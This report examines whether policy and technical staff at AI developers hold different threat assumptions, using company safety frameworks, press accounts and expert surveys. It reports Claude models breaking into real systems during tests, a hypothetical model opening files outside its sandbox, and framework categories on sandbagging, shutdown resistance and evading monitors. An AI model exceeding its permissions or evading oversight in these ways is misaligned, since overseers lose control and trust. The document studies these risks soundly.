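# Disagreement between policy and technical staff over which AI risks to plan for

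## Who advises on risk inside an AI developer, and what they can disagree about

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, get advice on risk from two kinds of employees. Policy staff work on government affairs, policy research, usage rules or regulatory compliance. Technical safety staff evaluate models, build safeguards or research alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. A natural guess is that policy staff fear a criminal or hostile state using a powerful model, while technical staff fear a model escaping human control. If so, executives hear conflicting advice on which dangers to prepare for, and a company that follows the wrong advice may put its safeguards in the wrong place.

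Little of this advice becomes public, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' published rules, press reports and the accounts of people who have quit. These sources describe staff members' roles fairly well but reveal much less about their opinions.

### The daily work

Much policy work at an AI developer resembles the government relations work of any large company. When Anthropic set up a research body called the Anthropic Institute in March 2026, it also described the agenda of its separate Public Policy team, which covered model safety and transparency, protections for people who pay electricity bills, infrastructure investment, export controls and democratic leadership in AI. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, described some of this work in more detail after its draft of a federal AI safety bill reached the press in the autumn of 2026. The commentator Zvi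 Mowshowitz reprinted Cimino's statement, with his own objections, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino explained that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language for a few congressional offices. It left out some ideas, partly because they were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy language. He also had to take into account members of Congress who are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not also limit regulation.

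Technical staff work directly on the models. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes people who develop methods and datasets for training its model, Claude, and who test whether models stay honest and harmless across a wide range of circumstances.

Policy and technical staff usually answer to different executives. OpenAI's global policy chief in September 2026 was Chris Lehane, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. The company's safety teams had come under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, in a July 2026 reorganisation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, citing Wired.

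Policy and technical staff probably also see different evidence, though the record here is patchy. Someone who runs tests sees scores, transcripts and failed runs, while someone who drafts a bill sees statutes, legislators' objections and perhaps a summary of the tests, which can leave out a good deal. In September 2026 the US congressman Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during testing. The company had assured him that its normal safeguards would have prevented them, and he replied that nobody outside could evaluate the assurance while Anthropic withheld the logs. A policy employee can presumably ask for the logs, but would have much the same difficulty evaluating the assurance without them.

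### A boundary that moves

The division between policy and technical staff is least clear in red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find out what harm it can do. In September 2025 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, about 15 researchers who probe models for dangerous skills in biology, cyberattack and autonomous action, was part of the policy division under cofounder Jack Clark. The company's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leadership. Goldman (2025) described the arrangement in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, written for Fortune, and quoted Clark calling it a "very intentional decision".

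Anthropic's Frontier Red Team did technical safety work. It ran thousands of tests, and the results could determine when stricter safeguards came into force. But the team also had an explicit mandate to publicise its findings. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) appeared under the heading "Policy", although it reported test results. Models showed early warning signs in cybersecurity and biology but fell short of the level at which Anthropic would see a substantially higher risk to national security.

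Goldman wrote that red teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat closer to technical research, but OpenAI's red teaming had also involved policy staff. OpenAI's notice for a talk, *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), introduced Lama Ahmad, a member of its Policy Research team, as the leader of its red-teaming efforts. Later that year, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) listed discovering new risks and stress-testing safeguards among the purposes of red teaming, along with public trust and the legitimacy of risk assessments. An engineer and a government affairs office could therefore want the same test for different reasons.

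The word "policy" also covers jobs with little in common. Policy researchers study what AI systems can do and how they will affect society, while lobbyists ask governments for particular laws. Anthropic separated the two in March 2026. It moved the red team into the new Institute under Clark, alongside teams that study how people use Claude and how AI affects jobs, and put Sarah Heck, a former White House and Stripe official, in charge of Public Policy. A third group, compliance staff, makes sure the company meets legal requirements. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reproduces the relevant legal texts in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for signatories to set measurable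 risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A compliance officer has to check whether the company's tiers are measurable, and can do so without an opinion on how likely a catastrophe is.

Some people have also done both technical and policy work. Logan Graham, who leads the red team, has a doctorate in machine learning and spent two years advising Britain's prime minister on science and technology. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's most prominent representative in Washington in September 2026 was Tom Brown, its chief compute officer.

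Jen Weedon, who teaches at Columbia University and researches red teaming, told Goldman that a red team's place in the organisational chart shapes its incentives. She argued that by putting the team under policy, Anthropic was treating catastrophic risks as political, reputational and regulatory problems as well as technical ones. Any comparison of "policy views" with "technical views" also depends on which group includes the red team, and at Anthropic that changed within a year. Even whether a team exists can be disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed both the Financial Times's report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

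### The parts of a threat assumption

Advice on risk rests on a threat assumption, which is a belief about who or what would cause a harm, how it would happen, how likely and how severe it is, and how soon it could occur. The advice also needs a baseline, because the danger a model adds depends on what people could do without it.

The causes of AI risk fall into a few broad groups. Misuse is harm caused by people who use an AI system for harmful ends. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Loss of control is people no longer being able to reliably correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but people may still be able to switch a misaligned system off.

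The cause of an incident can stay unclear even after it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in the three break-ins that troubled Casar, Claude models were running without cyber safeguards for a test and reached the internet because the test environment was misconfigured. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list, which says the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reported that the company's own August analysis named motivated reasoning and recklessness as possible faults in the models, in addition to the faults in the set-up. The diagnosis matters because misconfiguration calls for better test environments, while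 recklessness calls for changes to how the company trains the model.

The baselines against which developers measure a model's risk get less attention but can matter as much. In the texts METR compares, OpenAI measures a model's help to would-be makers of biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Neither baseline includes the free models a novice could download today.

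### From assumption to plan

By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe risks the developer tracks and what it will do about them. Most follow similar steps. The company chooses which risks to track, guided by what METR calls threat models, or plausible pathways to catastrophe. For each risk, it sets a threshold, a level of capability at which the model would need stronger protection. It then tests how close a model is to that threshold. If the model reaches it, the company adds safeguards, chiefly security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and limits on what users can get out of the model. Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, delay it or stop. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment.

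Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Goldman reported that, based on the red team's assessments, the company released the model under stricter rules as a "precautionary and provisional action", tightened the security of the weights and blocked answers that might help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon.

A company that fails to list a risk in the first step is unlikely to build a regular test for it. Open-ended testing can partly remedy this. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes some red-teaming campaigns that look for known violations of the company's rules and others that explore areas where the company has no clear rule yet.

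A hypothetical test shows how much advisers' conclusions can depend on their assumptions. Ninety volunteers with basic science training attempt a harmless planning task that resembles one stage of making a dangerous pathogen. Four of the 30 who have only a search engine succeed, compared with 8 of the 30 who have an older AI model that anyone can download and 9 of the 30 who have the developer's new model. In two sessions, the new model also tries, unprompted, to open files outside the test environment. Two advisers, Ruth and Peter, read these results.

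| Part of the assumption | Ruth | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | People who misuse the model | The model's own unintended aims |
| Route | A novice gets help with a pathogen | The model exceeds its permissions during long unattended jobs |
| Likelihood | 20 serious attempts a year | Few attempts at pathogens; frequent breaches of permissions |
| Severity | Thousands of deaths | People lose the ability to correct the system |
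| Date | From the day of release | Within two years, starting inside the company |
| Baseline | A search engine | The older downloadable model |

Ruth sees success rise from 13% to 30%. With groups this small, the 95% range around that gain runs from roughly −4 to +37 percentage points, so the trial is compatible with no effect and with a very large one. Peter compares 9 successes with 8 and sees almost no gain. Even if he accepted Ruth's 20 attempts a year, his baseline would give about 0.7 extra successes at this stage (20 × 1/30), a fifth of the 3.3 that hers gives (20 × 5/30).

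Ruth and Peter, who could each work in either department, therefore want different plans. Ruth wants stronger filters on biology questions, identity checks for researchers who need an exemption, and a delay in the release until a larger trial narrows the range. She attributes the two file episodes to a badly built test environment. Peter bases his plan on those episodes. He wants the company to start monitoring the model's actions live and limiting its own staff's use of the model immediately. He sees little benefit in delaying the release, because the harm he expects could begin before any customer uses the model.

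Real results can be just as ambiguous. According to Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, which drew on a TIME investigation, a controlled trial in February 2025 suggested that a forthcoming Claude model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Five members of the red team spent hours on the data in a hotel room and still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days.

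### Four disagreements that look alike

Ruth and Peter disagree mainly about facts, and evidence from a bigger trial or a careful look at the two odd sessions could bring them closer. Such disputes can also arise within a single department. Among 17 AI safety experts interviewed in 2023 and 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree and two explicitly rejected it.

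People can also agree on every probability and differ over how much a harm matters. Some of Anthropic's critics want the company to prioritize present-day harms, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm or reinforce stereotypes, over catastrophes. This is partly a factual dispute, because some critics think the catastrophes are far-fetched. But someone who agrees that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand may still put a smaller, certain harm first, and no experiment will prove them wrong.

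Advisers can also disagree about what a company can achieve or say politically. A policy adviser may fully share a colleague's fear and still advise against a proposal because Congress would reject it. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from indifference. Cimino presented the draft bill as containing only part of what Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz acknowledged that a draft bill is a request and need not be an ideal, but he still took the text as a sign of which compromises the company would accept.

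The last kind of disagreement is about who should be responsible for a risk. In 2025, Anthropic assigned conversations that encourage self-harm to a safeguards team under technical leadership, and weapons risks to the red team under policy. A harm that neither team covered could go unassigned even if everyone thought it was serious. OpenAI's July reorganisation raises a similar question. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, defended the change by arguing that safety work needs "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions, Engadget reported. A colleague could agree with him about every danger and still think that safety staff should report to someone outside research.

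### The conflict with commercial aims

All of these disagreements are easy to confuse with the conflict between safety and commercial aims, in which people may agree about the danger but disagree about how much commercial gain to give up to avoid it. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Goldman that the test of Anthropic's seriousness is whether it will put its business interests second to national security concerns "raised by its policy team". In his account, the policy staff favor caution, which conflicts with the company's business interests.

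David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in 2026 was similar. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major launches. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes a statement in which Robinson sided with other departed staff and complained that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". By Mowshowitz's account, Robinson is not much worried about human extinction, the fear that drove some of the others to leave. People who held quite different assumptions about the risks had come to the same complaint about their employers.

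The two can be roughly separated by asking whether the disagreement would remain if delay cost no money. Ruth and Peter would still disagree, because they would spend the extra time on different work. The conflict that Lin describes would mostly disappear. The test is imperfect because money can influence which threats people find plausible. Security experts told Goldman that the red team's warnings also help Anthropic's business in Washington, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of frightening lawmakers into rules that would hurt its rivals. Amodei called that "an outrageous lie". In a later reply to another critic, which Mowshowitz reprinted, he listed safety measures that had hurt the company commercially, including strong biological safeguards adopted after worrying trial results. That is some evidence against the accusation,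 though a company can lose money on one precaution and still choose convenient assumptions about another.

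## Surveys: whether policy and technical experts expect different harms

In the one large survey of experts that sorts its respondents by profession, policy specialists and computer scientists made much the same forecasts. This is some evidence against the idea that policy people fear misuse while technical people fear AI escaping control. But most of the forecasts were about how quickly AI will advance and spread, and people who agree on that can still plan for different dangers. Most of the respondents also work outside AI companies, and no AI developer seems to have published a poll of its own staff on the subject.

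### Similar forecasts from four professions

The large survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The institute sends experts five or six questions about the future of AI roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. In all, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists took part in at least one round.

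LEAP gives panellists a reason to report what they believe, even if their employer would like them to sound more worried or more relaxed. The institute pays experts about $2,000 a year for taking part, plus prizes for accuracy. Nearly every question has written rules for deciding which answer was right.

Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the four groups' answers were small and rarely statistically significant. The institute compared each pair of groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress, for a total of 408 comparisons. Of these, 32 (7.8%) were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance would produce about 20 if the groups held identical views. The excess is hard to interpret because the same people answered many related questions, so false positives tend to come in clusters.

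This agreement between groups hides a lot of disagreement between individuals. One question asked how likely AI is to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' famous Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. To measure such disagreement across questions, the institute pooled the experts' forecasts and split the total variance in two:

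total variance = average variance within each expert's own forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

Uncertainty within each expert's own forecast made up 49% of the total, and disagreement between experts made up the other 51%. That disagreement includes both gaps between the professions and differences within each profession. Because the professions' typical answers were so close, the gaps between them can account for only a small share. An executive who knew only that an adviser came from policy could therefore predict very little about the adviser's forecasts.

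LEAP found no difference between its 76 computer scientists and 119 policy specialists. It would probably have detected a large difference, but it could have missed a modest one. By a standard power calculation, a test on samples of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller gap.

The bigger limitation is that the panel's main questions in the first three rounds covered the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI, AI's electricity consumption, private investment, driverless taxis, AI companions, drug discovery and mathematics. A policy specialist and a computer scientist could both give the median forecast, that AI will assist 18% of working hours by 2030, and still disagree as sharply as Ruth and Peter did about which danger to guard against next.

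### LEAP's questions about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about risk in its ninth survey round, in May and June 2026. According to its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress before 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

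Two advisers who disagree about how fast AI will improve will probably also disagree about how dangerous it is. Disagreement about pace is therefore a plausible cause of a split between policy and technical people, but it seems to be a weak one, at least among outside experts, because LEAP's four professions mostly agree about pace.

Forecasters in this round most often expected the smaller event, with at least 50 deaths, to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Errors in a power grid can happen without a criminal or an AI with aims of its own, so the most common answers don't fit neatly on either side of the supposed division between policy and technical staff.

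In their written reasons, the experts disagreed over whether smaller disasters would push governments to adopt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Policy experience might matter more for this question than for a mathematics benchmark. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the round gives a single figure for all experts on each risk question, so it doesn't show whether the professions were as similar on these questions as on the 2025 ones.

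### 272 experts and 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked about harm in much more detail in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It had three rounds, from September to November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

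The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. For each risk they knew about, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. The experts did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new measures specific to AI, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

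These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, in order of the chance of catastrophe:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
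| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

The order means little, because the severity scores are almost identical and the intervals overlap. The definition of catastrophe also treats a wave of cyberattacks that costs $100 billion the same as a war that kills a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind was easiest to imagine.

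The panel's figures that best match the dispute between misuse and misalignment are 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% for AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes. With pragmatic mitigations, these fall to 12% and 9%. The panel seems to have considered both dangers serious, and misuse slightly more so.

But the comparison is weak for two reasons. The top risk in the table, "dangerous capabilities", covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures, so an expert worried about misalignment may have expressed much of that worry there. The experts also rated only the risks they said they understood. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 in AI pursuing its own goals, so comparing 21% with 17% partly compares two sets of people. Saeri and colleagues list as a possible bias that specialists tend to fear whatever they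 study. If so, each risk was rated by people inclined to rate it highly.

One question avoided this problem by asking all the experts to choose, from all 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. Their choices were widely scattered. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%), deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Even the top concern got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if the experts had picked three at random.

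Experts on this panel would give a company conflicting advice about which risks to plan for, but it's less clear whether they would disagree along professional lines. The panel included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists, but neither the paper nor its supplementary tables compare these groups' answers. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could attempt the comparison if the files record professions. It would still reveal little about AI developers, because only nine of the 227 experts who reported their type of organisation worked at a leading AI company. Twelve worked in government and 102 at universities.

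The written comments show what some of the conflict is about. On AI pursuing its own goals, some experts expected substantial or severe harm, and argued that models had already shown an ability to deceive while suitable controls were not yet in wide use. Others replied that AI has no real goals, and that any harm would come from human values built into the model. Three rounds of reading one another's comments did not settle this dispute about what kind of thing an AI system is, and another round would be unlikely to. Saeri and colleagues found particularly wide disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, where there is no historical record on which to base an estimate.

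They also distinguish disputes that better evidence could settle from disputes over values. Who is exposed to a risk is mostly a factual question, but who should be responsible for dealing with it depends partly on how much blame people attach to direct and indirect causes. The panel largely agreed that developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies should be the most responsible. Policy and technical staff at a developer could both accept that and still disagree about which department should do the work.

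### A wider gap among technical experts

The sharpest division in these surveys is among technical people. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, with no policy group. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some of the statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

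| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
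| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers and other technical experts disagree most about whether catastrophic risks are overstated and whether people could simply switch off a badly behaved AI. They disagree little about whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves. The two groups therefore seem to disagree less about whether misalignment could arise than about whether it would lead to loss of control. An engineer who expects the off switch to work has little reason to fund a plan for its failure.

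The sample appears to have included only seven safety researchers. They made up 9.3% of respondents in the published breakdown, and all of their averages in the table match whole numbers divided by seven. The 1.7-point gap between them and the academics is still too wide to attribute to ordinary sampling error, but the 0.36-point gap on self-preservation could easily be chance. A larger concern is that Field recruited most of the survey's safety researchers through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so their answers may reflect that programme more than the profession.

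Across the whole sample, the answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who thought AI would remain a tool without its own goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that they could turn off a misbehaving AI. People who expected self-preservation drives to emerge tended to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

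77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If these shares describe the same people, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements. They apparently thought the subject deserved attention, but less than it was getting, so a company would have trouble classifying advisers like them as either worried or unworried.

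Field also tested how well the experts knew some concepts from AI safety research. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) fairly well, 15% thought that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

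Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. If so, a company could reduce disagreement between its departments by giving everyone the same reading list. But the cause could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety. The correlation was also weak, at −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

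The survey also included a small experiment in which Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Their views barely changed, whichever text they had read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, and some respondents dropped out before this stage, but the result doesn't support the idea that missing information is the main problem. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a trial that brought sceptics and worried experts together. The two sides wanted largely different evidence before they would change their minds, which is another reason why shared reading might do little.

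Safety specialists also disagree among themselves. Those interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* were split over the scenario of a takeover by misaligned AI. One of Field's respondents thought the main misconception about catastrophic risk was that it would come from rogue AI, when the real danger was the slow accumulation of social damage such as fake news, inequality and military confrontation. Another blamed corporations that use AI unethically. A chief executive who asked technical staff which threat to plan for could get any of these answers.

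### From outside experts to company staff

LEAP provides the best evidence that profession matters little, but its policy group is made up of research staff, not corporate policy staff. The institute recruited them from organisations that lead the discussion of AI policy, such as Brookings, RAND, the AI Now Institute, GovAI and the Future of Life Institute. They mostly write research, whereas a developer's government affairs team has to win over legislators and defend the company's products. That work may attract different people or change their views over time.

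LEAP also groups people by their current employer, so a lobbyist and an engineer at OpenAI would presumably both count as industry employees. The industry group's results would therefore hide any split between policy and technical staff inside a developer. That group had 20 members from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia combined, too few to divide reliably by department.

People also choose whether to answer surveys. Field emailed about 1,090 people, and roughly one in ten replied. Saeri and colleagues invited experts directly or through colleagues, and 20% of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. LEAP compared its respondents with the people it had invited and found that employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the invited group but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money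 and effort where they will do the most good, made up 14% of the invited group and 28% of respondents. LEAP defines such ties broadly and includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.

Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to the overrepresented groups and found that their headline results barely changed. This suggests the overall forecasts are robust to the sample's makeup, but it doesn't show that intellectual community is unimportant. Reweighting cut the share of people with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12%, so even if they differed from everyone else by 20 percentage points on some question, the average would move by only about 3 points (0.16 × 20). Murphy and colleagues also used the unweighted answers to test for differences between groups.

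Policy and technical experts may give such similar answers because they belong to overlapping communities. Some of the think tanks in LEAP's policy group, including GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, work closely on the same questions as technical safety researchers. People who read the same papers and attend the same conferences may come to share assumptions, even if their jobs differ. Field's results fit this idea, since the safety researchers differed from other technical experts far more than academics differed from people in industry. Within a company, the main disagreement might then be between people who came from the AI safety community and those who did not, with some of each in both the policy and technical departments. None of these surveys tests that directly.

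How a survey recruits experts and words its questions may also matter more than the experts' professions. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance of an event caused by AI in any way, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly 15% by 2031. Saeri's panel gave weapons and cyberattacks alone a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. However, Saeri's experts could also count damage to democracy or privacy. Saeri's study also reports a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP's figures are medians.

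An executive takes advice from a few people, whose views may differ from the average in their profession. On the Millennium Prize question, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave answers above 81% and a quarter gave answers below 30%. If two experts were picked at random, the chance that one would be above 81% and the other below 30% is about one in eight (2 × 0.25 × 0.25). If policy specialists and computer scientists have the same spread of views, the chance is the same for a pair with one of each. A company's policy chief and its head of safety could therefore disagree sharply even if their professions agreed on average.

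People may also recommend different things at work than they do in a survey. LEAP pays for accuracy, and Saeri's panellists answered anonymously. Employees have to consider their manager, their budget and what they think the company can get through Congress. Open letters from AI company employees come closer to showing their real positions, but they include only the people who chose to sign.

A useful internal poll would ask policy and technical staff to divide 100 points among possible causes of harm, using the same baseline and dates. It would ask separately what they would advise the company to do, so that the results would distinguish differences in belief from differences in tactics. Anonymity would be difficult in a team as small as Anthropic's red team, where colleagues could probably guess who gave an unusual answer.

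## Company frameworks: which risks are listed, who advises and who decides

Without such a poll, outsiders can still read the rules AI developers use to choose which risks to track and to settle disagreements about them. OpenAI offers the clearest comparison because it has published two such documents, with different lists of risks. A group of leaders from several departments oversees one, and the legal department oversees updates to the other. The lists differ mostly because the documents have different purposes, though they could be mistaken for the two sides of a dispute between technical and policy staff.

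### Two lists at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's plan for severe risks, meaning those that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability, each with two thresholds: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by being able to break into many well-defended systems without human guidance. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

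A risk has to meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the level of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using existing tools, such as those available in 2021.
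5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure can repair it.

These criteria favour sudden harms that a company can test for. A slow loss of public trust in elections might be likely and very costly, yet it would probably fail the second and fifth criteria. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one source of the criteria. Meta's 2025 list was even shorter, covering only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

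The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, also tracked persuasion. The company dropped it in 2025, saying that many of the problems need solutions across society and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It now relies on a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, on its Model Spec (a guide to how its models should behave) and on investigations of influence operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI but did not think that excused OpenAI. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. If such a model is possible, it's hard to see why the harm it could do would not count as severe.

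Models no longer have to be tested for persuasion before release, so the decision also presumably shifted more of the work of handling that risk to the people who write and enforce usage rules. A model evaluator and a person who enforces those rules could agree about how dangerous persuasion is and still disagree about this shift.

The other list is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company released in May 2026 to explain how it meets AI laws. It covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its threshold for harm is far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

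The two lists overlap more than their headings suggest. For cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, the upper two of the three risk tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. Nuclear weapons appear only on the legal list, but in both documents OpenAI explains that it cannot fully study nuclear risks without access to classified information, and it concentrates on biological and chemical threats.

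OpenAI gives harmful manipulation a heading but no tiers. It calls its approach exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Persuasion, or something close to it, is therefore back on an OpenAI list, but OpenAI has not restored it to the standard tests.

The tiers for loss of control run from a model that deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations to one that can evade human control without monitors reliably noticing. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. The Preparedness Framework classes several of the same abilities as "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not yet track. These include acting for long periods without direction, deliberately underperforming in safety tests, resisting shutdown and undermining safeguards.

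The Preparedness Framework also treats misalignment as a possible cause of the harms it tracks. OpenAI plans one set of safeguards against malicious users and another against misaligned models, since either could carry out a cyberattack. Both documents therefore cover misuse and misalignment, and neither reflects only one side's concerns.

### Why the lists differ

The law explains much of the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice. Signatories to the Code must always assess those four risks, so OpenAI would have had to include manipulation even if the people drafting the framework thought it was a trivial risk. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion match the California law, as does part of the definition of loss of control, which includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion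 or theft if a person did it.

When OpenAI (2026) announced the legal document, it called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and explained that the framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. A company that writes its own plan can leave out a risk that it cannot yet measure. It can also set a high bar for harm so that the worst dangers get the most attention, and OpenAI gives this reason for its own bar.

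Google DeepMind's list is evidence against a simple contrast between legal and technical thinking. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, published five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, set a capability threshold for harmful manipulation alongside thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Google DeepMind's researchers may have judged the risk differently from OpenAI's. But the European Code had appeared that July, so the law could also have influenced the list.

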